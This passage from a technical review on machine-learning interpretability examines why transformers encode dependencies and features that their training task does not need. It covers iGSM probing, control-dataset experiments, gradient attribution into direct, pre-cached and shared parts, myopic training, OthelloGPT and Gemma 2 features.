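In question-last data, pre-caching the dependencies can help because the question might ask for any quantity. In question-first data, the model has enough information by the end of the problem statement to tell that the answer does not require F, and nothing in the solution depends on F's inputs. Yet Ye and colleagues' probe still detected about 98% of the dependencies of irrelevant quantities in the medium data.

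That is slightly lower than for question-last data, but the score drops by about as much when needed quantities are included. The probe therefore seems to work slightly less well in general on the medium question-first data, and there is no sign that the model specifically discards dependencies that the question has made irrelevant. On the hard data, the two formats never differ by more than 0.4 percentage points.

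Even in question-first data, the encoding could help the model answer, because the model can't identify the irrelevant variables until it has read enough of the problem. In the printed example, F's line comes right after the question about T. At that point, the model can't determine whether C's line will name F. If C's line does name F, the answer will require F and everything F depends on. Recording F's inputs is therefore a reasonable precaution, and the hidden states from F's line remain available after later lines show that F isn't needed.

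The question-first result therefore rules out only one explanation, that the model holds the dependencies at the end of the problem statement because the question might still require them. The training-data explanation remains possible, because dependencies help to predict later lines and because the answer might have required F. The byproduct explanation also remains possible, because the same parameters process F's line and the lines that matter. The result doesn't rule out the general reasoning explanation either. These conclusions assume that the encoding exists before V-probing supplies the names of the two quantities.

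### Whether the model learned to predict the question

In question-last data, the question is also part of the text to be predicted, and it comes immediately after the point where Ye and colleagues probe for dependencies. The generator chooses the question while building the problem, rather than picking it at random from the finished problem. It first collects some quantities and chooses as the question one that none of the others depends on yet. It then adds arrows until all the others feed into the question, and adds the irrelevant quantities last.

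In a long problem, the question therefore usually comes at the end of a chain that contains nearly everything else. A predictor that recorded the dependencies could make a good guess at it. In the backpack problem, T, F and R have the longest chains behind them. Narrowing eight equally likely quantities down to these three would save log₂(8/3), about 1.4 bits, and a predictor could do so only if it had worked out the chains behind F and R, which are irrelevant. (The guess can't be certain. The number of operations in a training problem is the smaller of two random numbers from 1 to 15, so roughly one problem in eight asks for something that takes a single operation.)

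The best available evidence on whether the model learned to make this guess comes from re-asking. The table shows how accurately the probe identified needed quantities in the medium data with the original question and then with the new one.

| Operations in the original problem | Question-last | Question-first |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 99.8% → 93.4% | 99.9% → 98.5% |
| 20 | 98.7% → 94.9% | 99.5% → 98.1% |
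| 21 | 97.9% → 95.7% | 99.4% → 98.3% |
| 22 | 96.9% → 95.6% | 99.3% → 98.5% |
| 23 | 94.7% → 95.9% | 99.2% → 98.2% |

At 15 operations, accuracy falls by 6.4 points when the question comes last and by 1.4 when it comes first. This fits the previous section's suggestion that a question-last model predicts the question and doesn't fully correct itself, whereas a question-first model doesn't need to predict it.

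But re-asking also changes the problem's difficulty, as Ye and colleagues note in the follow-up. The backpack problem takes seven operations with its original question, one if the question asks for D, and ten if it asks for R. The question-last format is also more sensitive to difficulty. Without re-asking, its accuracy falls by 5.1 points when problems go from 15 to 23 operations, while question-first accuracy falls by 0.7.

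Longer solutions are unlikely to explain the drop at 15 operations, though. Most of the quantities in such a problem are needed to answer the original question, so a new question will usually need fewer operations. This probably explains why re-asking raises question-last accuracy from 94.7% to 95.9% at 23 operations. Many of the new questions need few enough operations to fall within the model's training range, which more than makes up for any harm from the surprise. On the hard data, re-asking lowers accuracy at every length.

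A better rival explanation is that re-asking changes how many quantities are needed. In the backpack problem, six of the eight quantities are needed for the original question, but only one is needed if the question asks for D. Ye and colleagues trained the probe on ordinary problems, so it could have learned that most quantities in a long problem are needed. It would then make more mistakes after re-asking, even if the model had never predicted a question. This bias would probably cause more errors in the question-last format, where the model has to work out what is needed after reading the problem and the probe may have a weaker signal.

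The model's written solutions give the guessing explanation little support. If the model computed unneeded quantities because it guessed wrong, it should compute more of them when the question comes last. In the medium data, it computed slightly fewer. After Ye and colleagues re-asked 15-operation problems, correct solutions contained an average of 0.09 unneeded quantities in the question-last format and 0.10 in the question-first format. For 20-operation problems, the figures were 0.12 and 0.15. In the hard data, the question-last figure was higher at five of the six lengths tested, but by at most 0.07 (0.43 against 0.36 at 31 operations). Guessing might explain that small difference, but the model computes nearly as many unneeded quantities when it reads the question first, so most of them need another explanation, such as a general bias towards treating quantities as needed.

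Re-asking had almost no effect on the probe for dependencies. In the medium question-first data, the scores for irrelevant quantities changed by at most 0.3 points. So even if the model guesses the question, there is no sign that the encoding of dependencies relies on a correct guess.

A more direct test would give a question-last model the problem statement and measure the probability it assigns to each possible question. If the original question gets far more probability than the alternatives, the model has learned to predict it. A separate test could then compare each re-asked problem with an ordinary problem that has the same number of operations and the same share of needed quantities.

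### Training runs that would separate the explanations

To test whether the encoding exists because it helps prediction, we would have to train models for which it does not help. One way is to compute the loss only on solutions, so that the model still reads the problem statement but isn't trained to predict it. This is easy to do, since Ye and colleagues already left selected tokens out of the loss in their follow-up. With errors inserted at the highest rate, average accuracy was 97.7% with those tokens left out and 97.5% with them included. Leaving out whole problem statements is a bigger change and might slow learning, so the comparison should be between models that solve problems about equally well.

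Another change is to write problem statements in which recording what depends on what wouldn't help a model predict the text. The generator could list all the names at the top, then write each quantity's line before the lines of its inputs, drawing those inputs at random from the names that don't have a line yet. A model would need to track only which quantities already have a line to predict which names can appear in the next one.

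This order also removes the need for precautions if the question comes first. The X, E, Y problem would begin with the question about Y, followed by Y = X + 2, E = 3 + X and X = 3 + 2. By E's line, the model has enough information to determine that the answer doesn't require E, because Y's line doesn't use E and, in this order, no line after E's can use it.

For each type of training, the table shows what the model could still gain from recording the dependencies of a quantity that turns out to be irrelevant.

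| Question | Loss | Problem text | Remaining uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | All tokens | As in iGSM | Predicting later lines, the question and the solution |
| Last | Solutions only | As in iGSM | Being ready for any question |
| First | All tokens | As in iGSM | Predicting later lines, and precaution while reading |
| First | Solutions only | As in iGSM | Precaution while reading |
| First | Solutions only | Each quantity before its inputs | None |

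If irrelevant dependencies were still decodable in the last case, the training-data explanation would fail for that model, though either of the other two explanations could still be right. If the dependencies were decodable in the first four cases but not in the last, that would suggest the model had been recording them in case they were needed. If they were already missing once the loss covered only solutions, even with the question last, Davis's explanation would have strong support.

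A missing encoding in the last case could also arise because putting the question first makes the task easier. The model can mark the needed quantities in a single pass through the lines, so it might never learn how other pairs of quantities are related. To check for this, the experimenter should train another model on the same lines with the question last, so that it has to be ready for any question. If a probe finds the dependencies in that model but not in the question-first one, then the text and the network can produce the encoding, and the question-first model lacked it because it had no use for it.

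## Training experiments in which a feature has no use

In simpler versions of this test, researchers have trained other networks on tasks in which some property of the input can't help, and then probed for that property.

### Holding a property constant

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy ran one of the first direct tests on language, in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Tense can matter for this, since "He owned a boat" doesn't imply "He owns a boat". So they took a standard set of 392,702 training pairs and kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in this control dataset, so it can't help the network choose an answer. They built two more control datasets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects.

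For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large random samples of the full collection, where the property varies and might help. They then froze the networks and trained probes on other sentences, half with the property and half without. Different words carried the property in the probe's training and test sentences, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising words. The table gives the range of probe accuracy across four types of network.

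| Property | Word vectors at the start | Property might help | Property can't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | Pretrained | 80–83% | 78–83% |
| Subject number | Pretrained | 77–82% | 76–80% |
| Object number | Pretrained | 73–76% | 72–75% |
| Tense | Random | 61–64% | 61–63% |
| Subject number | Random | 67–70% | 67–71% |
| Object number | Random | 64–65% | 62–64% |

Making a property useless never lowered a network's score by more than 2.6 percentage points. When the networks started without pretrained word vectors, which come from earlier training on a large body of text, the accuracy for tense fell much further, to between 61% and 64%. Most of what the probes detected about tense therefore came from that earlier training. A network can encode a property that its current task doesn't require because an earlier task produced the encoding. Ye and colleagues trained their iGSM model from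 scratch, so earlier training can't explain its encoding of dependencies.

The control datasets have two weaknesses. The rules for labelling tense agreed with the standard labels on only 89% of sentences, so tense probably wasn't perfectly constant. And when tense is held constant, so that the main verb is never in the present tense, training doesn't reward the network for ignoring tense. Testing whether training discards useless information requires data in which that information varies.

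### A letter that says nothing about the answer

In a second experiment, Ravichander and colleagues used strings of up to 30 letters, each a or b. The network had to report whether two strings, the premise and the hypothesis, began with the same letter. The researchers then inserted the letter c at a random place after the first letter, following one of four rules, and trained a probe to detect whether a string contained c.

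| Condition | Strings that contain c | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A random half | 90.3% |
| Uncorrelated | Premises that begin with a | 93.6% |
| Partial cue | Premises and hypotheses that begin with a | 91.1% |
| Full cue | Both strings, whenever their first letters match | 100% |

Always giving the more common answer would score 50.2%. The network solved its own task perfectly in all four conditions. The name "uncorrelated" is slightly misleading, because a c in the premise reveals that the premise begins with a, and the network could use that instead of the first letter. In the noise condition, c has no use. The network also didn't have to predict the text, so Davis's objection doesn't apply. Even so, the probe detected c nine times out of ten.

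*Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives a formal reason why this is possible. A representation is sufficient if the best possible prediction can be computed from it, and minimal if it contains nothing beyond what that prediction requires. A sufficient representation that also carries an unrelated variable is still sufficient, though not minimal. The loss alone therefore does not push a network to discard c, and any pressure to do so must come from something else, such as limited capacity.

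Spare capacity does seem to affect how reliably probes can find c. Ravichander and colleagues varied the size of the network's hidden state from 10 to 600 units. Accuracy on the main task stayed the same, but in all four conditions probes found c less reliably in the smaller networks. Probes with one or two layers and 10 to 1,000 units all scored well above chance, and larger probes weren't consistently better.

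It is unclear how much spare room the iGSM model has for storing dependencies between quantities. A hard problem can state 28 quantities, which form 756 ordered pairs, and one hidden state has 768 numbers. But the model can spread the information over many positions, and most pairs have no dependency to store.

Ravichander and colleagues also tried to remove c from the network's representations. They trained a second classifier to detect c while training the network to make that classifier fail. In the noise condition, the classifier's accuracy ended up below the majority baseline. But a new probe trained afterwards detected c with an accuracy of at least 94.5%, higher than before the attempt. The network still encoded c and had only learned to defeat the classifier it was trained against.

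### What training suppresses

The 90.3% figure doesn't show whether training preserved c or weakened a stronger trace of it, because there is no figure from an untrained network to compare it with. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, compared trained and untrained image networks. They trained each network to classify objects by shape, texture or colour, with the three features varying independently.

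Much of the information was available before training. In one untrained network, a probe could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer. In a second set of images, which showed large letters made of small letters, a probe could identify the large or the small letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. Training on one feature made that feature easier to decode, unless it was already perfectly decodable. The other features became harder to decode but stayed above chance.

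Useful features weren't always preserved either. When two features both predicted the right answer perfectly, the networks favoured the one that had been easier to decode before training. The other sometimes became harder to decode than in the untrained network. A variable that isn't encoded may therefore have been useful but redundant.

Training can weaken a feature that the loss ignores. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied a small network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. Because the features share those four numbers, an unneeded one can interfere with the reconstruction of the others. When they trained only 15 of the outputs, the feature for the remaining output weakened, though more flexible probes could still detect traces of it. Interference might also explain why Ravichander and colleagues found less of c in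 smaller networks, where features are more crowded, but nobody has tested that.

A network's activation function, the step that makes each unit's response nonlinear, also affects what the network keeps. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) compared two activation functions in networks with one hidden layer. With tanh, the hidden layer came to reflect the structure of the answers, while with ReLU it kept more of the structure of the input. GPT-2 uses a smooth relative of ReLU, but it is unclear whether the result applies to transformers.

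The strength of an encoding is a poor guide to its importance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to output two features at once. The easy one was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature nonetheless accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output, and the hard one for only around 5%. Features also accounted for more of the variance if the network learned them earlier or if they appeared more often in training. Transformers trained on letter sequences, brackets and simple English sentences had similar biases.

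All of these features were useful for the task, so the experiments don't directly test useless ones. But they suggest that a dependency running through several lines, which is a hard feature, could leave only a faint signal even when the task requires it.

### Surface properties and computed ones

The letter c is a surface property because it appears in the text. A network only has to carry some trace of one letter to the end of the string to encode it. A network has to compute a dependency such as that of F on C in the backpack problem, because the dependency runs through three links and no sentence names both quantities.

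The best reply to the claim that the encoding of dependencies is merely a by-product is that a trained transformer does much better than a random one on dependencies between quantities that never share a sentence. Leftover traces of the input do not explain that difference. Incidental encoding of surface properties is common and doesn't require training. In one experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, a probe could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. The reply is therefore much weaker for pairs like E and X, which appear in the same line.

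*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) kept the body of each transformer random and trained only the layers that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens. These transformers still solved all four tasks perfectly, including modular addition. V-probing is a restricted version of the same procedure, since it trains a linear classifier and a small change to the embedding layer. The random transformer in Ye and colleagues' comparison was therefore a fairly demanding baseline, more so than a random network with an ordinary probe.

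A simple computed property might still arise by accident. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, discusses a report that probes could read from the language model LLaMA-2-13B whether exactly one of two unrelated features was present. One commenter suggested that the model computes the first feature slightly differently when the second is present, and the probe detects the difference. Another expected such accidents to be rarer for more complex combinations.

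The evidence in the thread is mixed. A commenter who tried a different model and dataset got over 90% accuracy on each feature but at most 75% on the combination. A probe can reach 75% just by checking whether at least one feature is present. If accidents become rarer with complexity, they are unlikely to explain dependencies with three links.

The closest test with transformers is in *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026). Jiang trained small four-layer models on strings of two types of bracket. One group of models had to report the type of the innermost open bracket, and the other had to report how many brackets were open. The second group had no use for the type, because counting open brackets doesn't require matching each closing bracket to its partner.

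Jiang then probed both groups for the type, at points where a closing bracket had just exposed one opened at least eight tokens earlier. The test strings were matched so that neither the bracket counts nor the last four tokens predicted the type. In the third layer, the probe scored 96% on the transformers trained to report the type and 54% on those trained to report the number, with chance at 50%. A more flexible probe did no better on the second group. Although the input contained every bracket, the models did not compute the type in a form the probes could read when they had no use for it.

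The contrast did not reproduce in models with 1.4 billion parameters that had already been trained on ordinary text. Probes read the type from these models with 84% to 87% accuracy. For one of them, Pythia-1.4B, probe accuracy was 86% before any training on brackets, although bracket counts may account for part of that. The encoding probably came from pretraining, much as the encoding of tense came from the pretrained word vectors.

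Counting brackets also doesn't require a circuit for matching them, so the small-model result is evidence against input traces but not against circuit sharing. Another of Jiang's experiments comes closer to testing circuit sharing. Its strings had four types of bracket, and the models had to report only which of two groups the innermost open bracket belonged to. To do this, a model has to find the right bracket, and it might retrieve the bracket's exact type in the process.

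A probe identified the exact type up to 59% of the time in the transformers. Jiang compares this with a chance rate of 25% and concludes that much of the finer distinction survived. That baseline seems too low, because a probe that could read only the group and guessed within it would score about 50%. The probe beat that score by at most about nine points in the transformers, and by only about one point in Mamba, a different kind of sequence model, where it scored 51%.

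Circuit sharing is a more plausible explanation for the encoding of dependencies in iGSM than for the encoding of bracket types. A bracket's exact type is an extra detail that the models never had to report, whereas F's dependence on C is the same kind of fact as T's dependence on C, which the model needs. Testing whether training produces encodings through circuit sharing requires following the training signal itself, as Rofin and colleagues do with gradients.

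## Tracing useless features to their training signal

The gradient of a network's loss gives how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. Rofin and colleagues use gradients to investigate where a network gets features that don't help predict the next token. They split the gradient into parts according to the route each takes through the network, then estimate how much each part contributed to a particular feature. They define a feature as how far the hidden state at one layer and position extends in a certain direction, which is what a linear probe reads.

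### Three routes for the gradient

Let r be the hidden state at one layer and one position i. A parameter can affect the loss through r or along routes that avoid it. To separate the two, Rofin and colleagues use a stop-gradient, which leaves the value of r unchanged but treats it as a constant in the gradient computation, so no gradient flows through r. Let ∇Lⱼ be the gradient of the loss on the token predicted at position j, and ∇Lⱼˢᵍ the same gradient with the stop-gradient at r. Then ∇Lⱼ − ∇Lⱼˢᵍ is the part of the gradient that passed through r.

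| Part | Formula | Where the signal comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | ∇Lᵢ − ∇Lᵢˢᵍ | The next token, through r |
| Pre-cached | Sum of (∇Lⱼ − ∇Lⱼˢᵍ) over all j ≠ i | Later tokens, through r |
| Shared | Sum of ∇Lⱼˢᵍ over all j | Any token, along routes that avoid r |

Losses at positions before i do not depend on r, so they add nothing to the pre-cached part. The direct and pre-cached parts sum to Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ − Σⱼ ∇Lⱼˢᵍ. Adding the shared part, Σⱼ ∇Lⱼˢᵍ, gives the full gradient, Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ. The split is therefore exact for any network and any choice of hidden state.

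A network with one parameter θ and two positions shows what the parts mean. Its hidden states are h₁ = θx₁ and h₂ = θx₂. The first loss depends on h₁, and the second depends on both states, because position 2 can attend to position 1. By the chain rule, the derivative of the total loss is

(∂L₁/∂h₁)x₁ + (∂L₂/∂h₁)x₁ + (∂L₂/∂h₂)x₂

For h₁, the three terms are the direct, pre-cached and shared parts. If h₁ helps with neither prediction, the first two terms are zero. The third can still change θ to improve h₂, and any change in θ also changes h₁, which is the simplest form of circuit sharing.

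In a deeper network, some of the "shared" influence on upper layers may be pre-caching that took place in lower layers. Suppose r is in layer 2. A later position can read the layer-1 state at position i without going through r. If that trains layer 1 to prepare something at position i, the residual stream carries the result up into r, but the formula counts the signal as shared.

### Training with a route blocked

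Training a network without a route can show whether that route matters. To block pre-caching, Rofin and colleagues use Wu and colleagues' myopic training, in which later positions can still read earlier hidden states, but their losses do not train the earlier positions to be useful to them. Later positions can therefore benefit only from breadcrumbs, which are features that earlier positions learned for their own predictions. Wu and colleagues call the increase in loss from myopic training the myopia gap.

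The myopic models had much larger errors than ordinary ones on the sine task, where a position may need the sum of ten earlier sines. An ordinary two-layer transformer can compute one sine per position in its first layer and add them up in its second. Its error, scaled by how often the sum is needed, was between 0.003 and 0.096. The myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, and always answering zero would give an error of 1.26.

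On ordinary text the gap was small. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not read earlier positions at all reached 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues conclude that small language models rely mostly on breadcrumbs. In Pythia, a family of open models, the gap grew with size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. However, those models had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so the comparison shows the effect of switching to myopic training rather than using it from the start.

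Wu and colleagues found pre-caching in a multiplication experiment in which they padded the numbers with zeros to five or ten digits. The extra zeros are easy to predict, but a network can use those positions for calculations it will need later. With more padding, the ordinary model got better at multiplying, while the myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%.

Myopic training does not prevent circuit sharing, because the network still uses the same parameters at every position. To block sharing, Rofin and colleagues use untied training, in which one set of parameters processes the positions before a chosen point and a second set processes the rest. The second set still receives the first set's hidden states, and gradients still flow back through them. A feature that is useful only at later positions can therefore develop at earlier ones through pre-caching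 but not through sharing. When myopic and untied training are combined, nothing at the later positions affects what the first set of parameters learns.

They tried all four combinations on two toy tasks. In Majority, the network reads ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, then must output the most common one. The feature is which token has been most common so far. In Conditioned Majority, the network must output the token that most often came right after A. For example, the answer is C for the sequence A C B A C A B. A natural solution needs two layers. The first marks every position whose preceding token is A, and the second collects the tokens at the marked positions. This mark is the feature. Neither feature helps predict the next token during the first ten positions, because those tokens are random.

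In both tasks, probes read the feature least reliably from networks with both routes blocked, and restoring either route improved the readings. The Majority results are better evidence, because networks with both routes blocked still got 96% of first answers right. In Conditioned Majority, every myopic network failed to learn the task, reaching 76% accuracy while the others reached 99% or more. Those networks never built the two-layer circuit, so sharing had no working circuit to spread. Their weak encodings are therefore little evidence of what sharing can do by itself.

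### Measuring influence

The second way to study the routes is to take measurements during training without changing it. Rofin and colleagues first train a network normally and fit a linear probe to the finished network. They then repeat the training exactly, using the same random start and the same data in the same order. At each step of the second run, they compute a mismatch, defined as half the squared difference between the probe's output on the current network and its output on the finished one.

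The influence of one part of the gradient is the rate at which the mismatch changes as the parameters move along that part. In symbols, it is ⟨∇R, G⟩, where R is the mismatch and G is the part of the gradient. Training moves against the gradient, so a positive influence means that this part brought the feature closer to its final form. (The formula that Rofin and colleagues print for Adam, the optimiser they used, already has a minus sign in it. Taken literally, that would reverse the meaning, but they interpret positive values as support for the feature throughout.)

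Suppose the final reading is 1.0 and the current one is 0.4. The mismatch is half the squared difference between them, or 0.18. The next step raises the reading by 0.10, of which 0.02 comes from the direct part, 0.03 from the pre-cached part and 0.05 from the shared part. Multiplying each by the remaining distance, 0.6, gives influences of 0.012, 0.018 and 0.030. They add up to 0.060, close to the mismatch's actual fall of 0.055. Over a whole training run with small steps, the influences add up to roughly the initial mismatch.

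These accounts describe what each part did, which may not show what would have happened without it. A part with a small influence might have been essential early on, and other parts might have made up for the loss of one with a large influence. The blocked-route experiments test what happens without a part, but they produce a different network.

In Majority, the results are as expected. Sharing accounts for most of the feature's encoding until the tenth token, when the feature begins to help predict the next token and the pattern reverses. In Conditioned Majority, pre-caching accounts for the mark in the untied network, but the ordinary network shows no clear pattern. Rofin and colleagues suspect that it learned a shortcut instead of the intended circuit. Attribution can therefore be unclear even in a task designed to have a known solution, and we should expect it to be less clear in harder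 cases.

### The board in OthelloGPT

Othello is a harder case with many useless features. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and when a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs change colour. The original OthelloGPT was a 25-million-parameter transformer that learned only to predict legal moves in random games. Its input was a list of squares, yet a linear probe can read the owner of each disc from its hidden states. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the probe works if the labels are "mine" and "yours" but not if they are "black" and "white".

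Part of this could be traces of the input. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) notes that one can predict some of the board from facts such as who played on a square and how many moves ago, without working out any flips. It finds that the case that the model computes the board is strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels, which Rofin and colleagues also use.

They trained a smaller, six-layer version on about five million random games. At any point in a game, they call a square useful if changing the owner of its disc would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise. For instance, a disc in a full part of the board often makes no difference to the next move. Probes read useful squares better than useless ones at every layer, and the gap widened in deeper layers. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each part.

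| Part | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the direct interval includes zero, while the pre-cached and shared intervals are entirely positive. Rofin and colleagues conclude that the network learns these squares through the two indirect routes, and learns them less well because they lack the direct one. This may also help explain why other researchers found the network's board representation fragile in behavioural tests.

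Sharing seems to matter much more than pre-caching. If we take the midpoint of each interval as a rough estimate, the shared part contributes 6.4 to the useless squares, the pre-cached part 1.8 and the direct part −1.0. That makes sense, because a square that is useless now is often useful at another point in the game, when the network needs the same computation for it. However, some of the 6.4 may be pre-caching from lower layers.

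The results come from a single training run, so the intervals can't show how much the influences would vary between runs. They also cover only 16 central squares and every fourth move. For useless squares, the direct interval is wide and extends almost as high as the pre-cached one, so the data do not establish that pre-caching contributed more than direct learning.

Testing squares one at a time can also miss sets of features that are useful even though no single member is. For example, a move may be legal because of two different lines of discs. Changing a disc in either line leaves the move legal, so the test counts both discs as useless, although a good predictor has to keep track of at least one of the lines. Such cases should raise the direct influence on "useless" squares, so they don't explain why the estimate is near zero.

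Probes recovered much less of the board from a network trained myopically, which fits the general picture. But that network trained less stably and never predicted moves as well, so it might represent the board less fully because it learned less well in general.

### Stories

Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer networks on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each training text was 64 consecutive tokens from a random place in a story. The researchers probed the networks for 20 grammatical features, such as whether a word is a noun, and for the token's position in the original story, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end. The networks never received this position and could only infer it from the content.

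Probes recovered the grammatical features about equally well from myopic and ordinary networks, so the networks did not need pre-caching to learn them. Direct influence on these features was clearly larger than pre-cached influence at every layer. For story position, pre-cached influence was larger in the second and third layers. Grammar is useful for choosing the next word, whereas knowing how far along the story is might be more useful over a longer stretch. Rofin and colleagues compare only direct and pre-cached influence here, so the experiment does not show how much sharing contributes to either kind of feature.

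Myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, a gap of 0.76, compared with 0.12 in Wu and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment. Rofin and colleagues take this as a sign that coherent text requires pre-caching. The two experiments used different networks and texts, but they may also have blocked different gradients. To read an earlier position, attention multiplies that position's hidden state by two matrices. One produces a key, which affects how much attention the position gets, and the other produces a value, which is the information that attention passes on. Wu and colleagues cut the gradient before this multiplication, so losses at later positions still train the matrices to extract useful information from earlier ones. Rofin and colleagues describe cutting it afterwards. If their code does this, later losses can't train the matrices on earlier positions, and the network gets worse at extracting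 information from those positions as well as at pre-caching. Part of the 0.76 gap may therefore not be due to the loss of pre-caching.

### Code and formal structure in Gemma 2

Rofin and colleagues could examine only the finished network for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, because repeating the training of a large model would be too expensive. They took features from a sparse autoencoder at layer 15, removed one feature at a time at the token where it was most active, and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. The ratio Q is the total shift at later positions, up to ten tokens ahead, divided by the shift in the next prediction. Under certain approximations, Q equals the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence near the end of training.

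After dropping features whose removal had little effect, Rofin and colleagues had 14,565 left. Features related to code, mathematics, syntax or text structure were more common at both extremes of Q. Q varied more among these formal features, with one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale corresponding to a factor of about 5.1, compared with 3.4 for the rest. The highest Q, about 13,700, belonged to a feature for programming terms such as class and method definitions, and the lowest, 0.002, to one for references to scripts and stylesheets in web pages. When the researchers amplified features with a high Q, the model produced more code and punctuation than average, but amplifying features with a low Q had no such effect.

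They connect this to formal reasoning, on the idea that parsing code requires a network to store intermediate results for later. The "formal reasoning" category is broader than its name suggests, because it includes any feature that a small language model classified as syntax or text structure from another model's description. A very high Q can also result from a tiny denominator. In code, the next token is often almost certain, so removing a feature barely changes the next prediction, whatever its effect on later ones.

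Q also has two basic limits as evidence of why a model learned a feature. It leaves out sharing, which appeared to be the main source of useless features in Othello. It also measures what a feature does in the finished model, so a feature that the model learned to predict the next token would still have a high Q if later positions came to rely on it.

In a final experiment, Rofin and colleagues trained a linear map to predict tokens several places ahead from Gemma's hidden states. If pre-caching makes this prediction possible, the map should rely on features with a high Q, but it relied more on features with a low Q. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, though it may be somewhat weaker. A model could store an intermediate result that it needs for a later token but that a linear map can't use to predict that token. The dependencies in iGSM would be an example, since knowing that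 E depends on X isn't enough to predict the word five places later.

Other work has found clearer signs of preparation, such as the path-finding results in *Internal Planning in Language Models*. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that when one language model writes a rhyming couplet, features for candidate rhymes become active at the end of the first line. Neither result shows which part of the gradient produced the features.

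### From gradient parts to explanations

The pre-cached part falls mostly under the training-data explanation, because it consists of features that help with later tokens of the training text. In iGSM, those tokens include both later lines of the problem and the solution. A signal from the problem lines supports Davis's view that dependencies help to predict the text, while a signal from the solution means the network is preparing to answer. Rofin and colleagues' split adds the two signals together.

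The shared part corresponds to one kind of byproduct, a computation that runs where it has no use. No part corresponds to the other kind, input traces, because a probe may be able to read a trace from a network before training starts, and influence measures only what happens after that.

No separate part of the gradient corresponds to the general reasoning explanation either. The whole gradient comes from loss on the training text, so training never rewards a skill for being useful elsewhere. The resulting circuit could still be general, with one procedure for flipping discs that works in every direction from every square, or it could be a large set of rules for particular squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees to look for individual neurons that follow such rules. Both kinds of circuit could produce a large shared influence, since both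 run at moves where their output is useless.

If sharing turned out to be why the network computes irrelevant dependencies in iGSM, we would not need to assume an extra tendency towards generality to explain them. We can't tell from gradients whether the circuit would also help with new tasks, because that depends on what the trained network can do.

### Applying the method to iGSM

Nobody appears to have applied the gradient split to dep, the property that one quantity depends on another. The method needs a probe direction at a position that exists in the training text. Ye and colleagues used V-probing to read dep at an appended end marker that never occurs in training, so no training gradient passed through the hidden state there.

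A suitable probe would read the hidden states of the unmodified network. Its direction also has to mean the same thing in every example. This is easy in Othello, where the squares are always the same, but in iGSM the quantities change from problem to problem. One solution is to generate all problems from the same eight quantities but vary how they depend on each other. Each ordered pair of quantities can then have its own direction.

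The experimenter would put the question first and take readings at the end of a line about an irrelevant quantity, such as F in the backpack problem, and again at the end of the whole problem statement. At the end of most lines, the direct part should be close to zero, because the next word is nearly always "The". The experimenter would split the pre-cached part into two sums, one for the later lines of the problem and one for the solution. This needs no new theory, because the formula already sums over individual tokens.

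If most of the influence came from later problem lines, that would strongly support the training-data explanation. Influence from the solution would suggest that the network records F's inputs in case the answer needs F. If both were near zero and the shared part was large, circuit sharing would be the best explanation, especially if the result also held in the lower layers, where the shared part hides less pre-caching. The Othello result makes this last outcome plausible, because useless squares resemble useful ones in the same way that F's dependencies resemble the needed ones. The comparison is imperfect because a useless square may well matter a few moves later, while a solution that doesn't need F will never use F's inputs.

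The amount of compute required is a serious obstacle. Ye and colleagues trained a 12-layer network for 100,000 steps, and the method needs a full second run with extra gradient calculations. For Othello, Rofin and colleagues had to limit their experiment to a quarter of the board, a six-layer network and 5,000 steps. A version that needs less compute should probably use shorter problems as well as a smaller network, because Ye and colleagues found that four-layer networks did badly on iGSM even when they were much wider.

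Blocking the routes has its own problems, though it looks simpler. A myopic network would probably fail at iGSM for the same reason it failed at Conditioned Majority, and a missing encoding would then mean little. Untied training could give the problem statement and the solution separate parameters, but needed and unneeded lines would still share parameters. Giving unneeded lines their own parameters would prevent that, but it would also mark those lines by making their hidden states look different, so the network would no longer have to work out which quantities the answer depends on.

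## Probing pretrained models: traces of the input and computed values

Repeating a large model's training to follow its gradients usually takes too much compute, so most of the evidence about irrelevant variables in pretrained models comes from probing the trained network. Ye and colleagues' claim about dependencies requires that the model has computed something. But a probe can also succeed when the hidden state contains only copies of the input, or a mixture of those copies from which many quantities can be read.

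### Details nobody asked about

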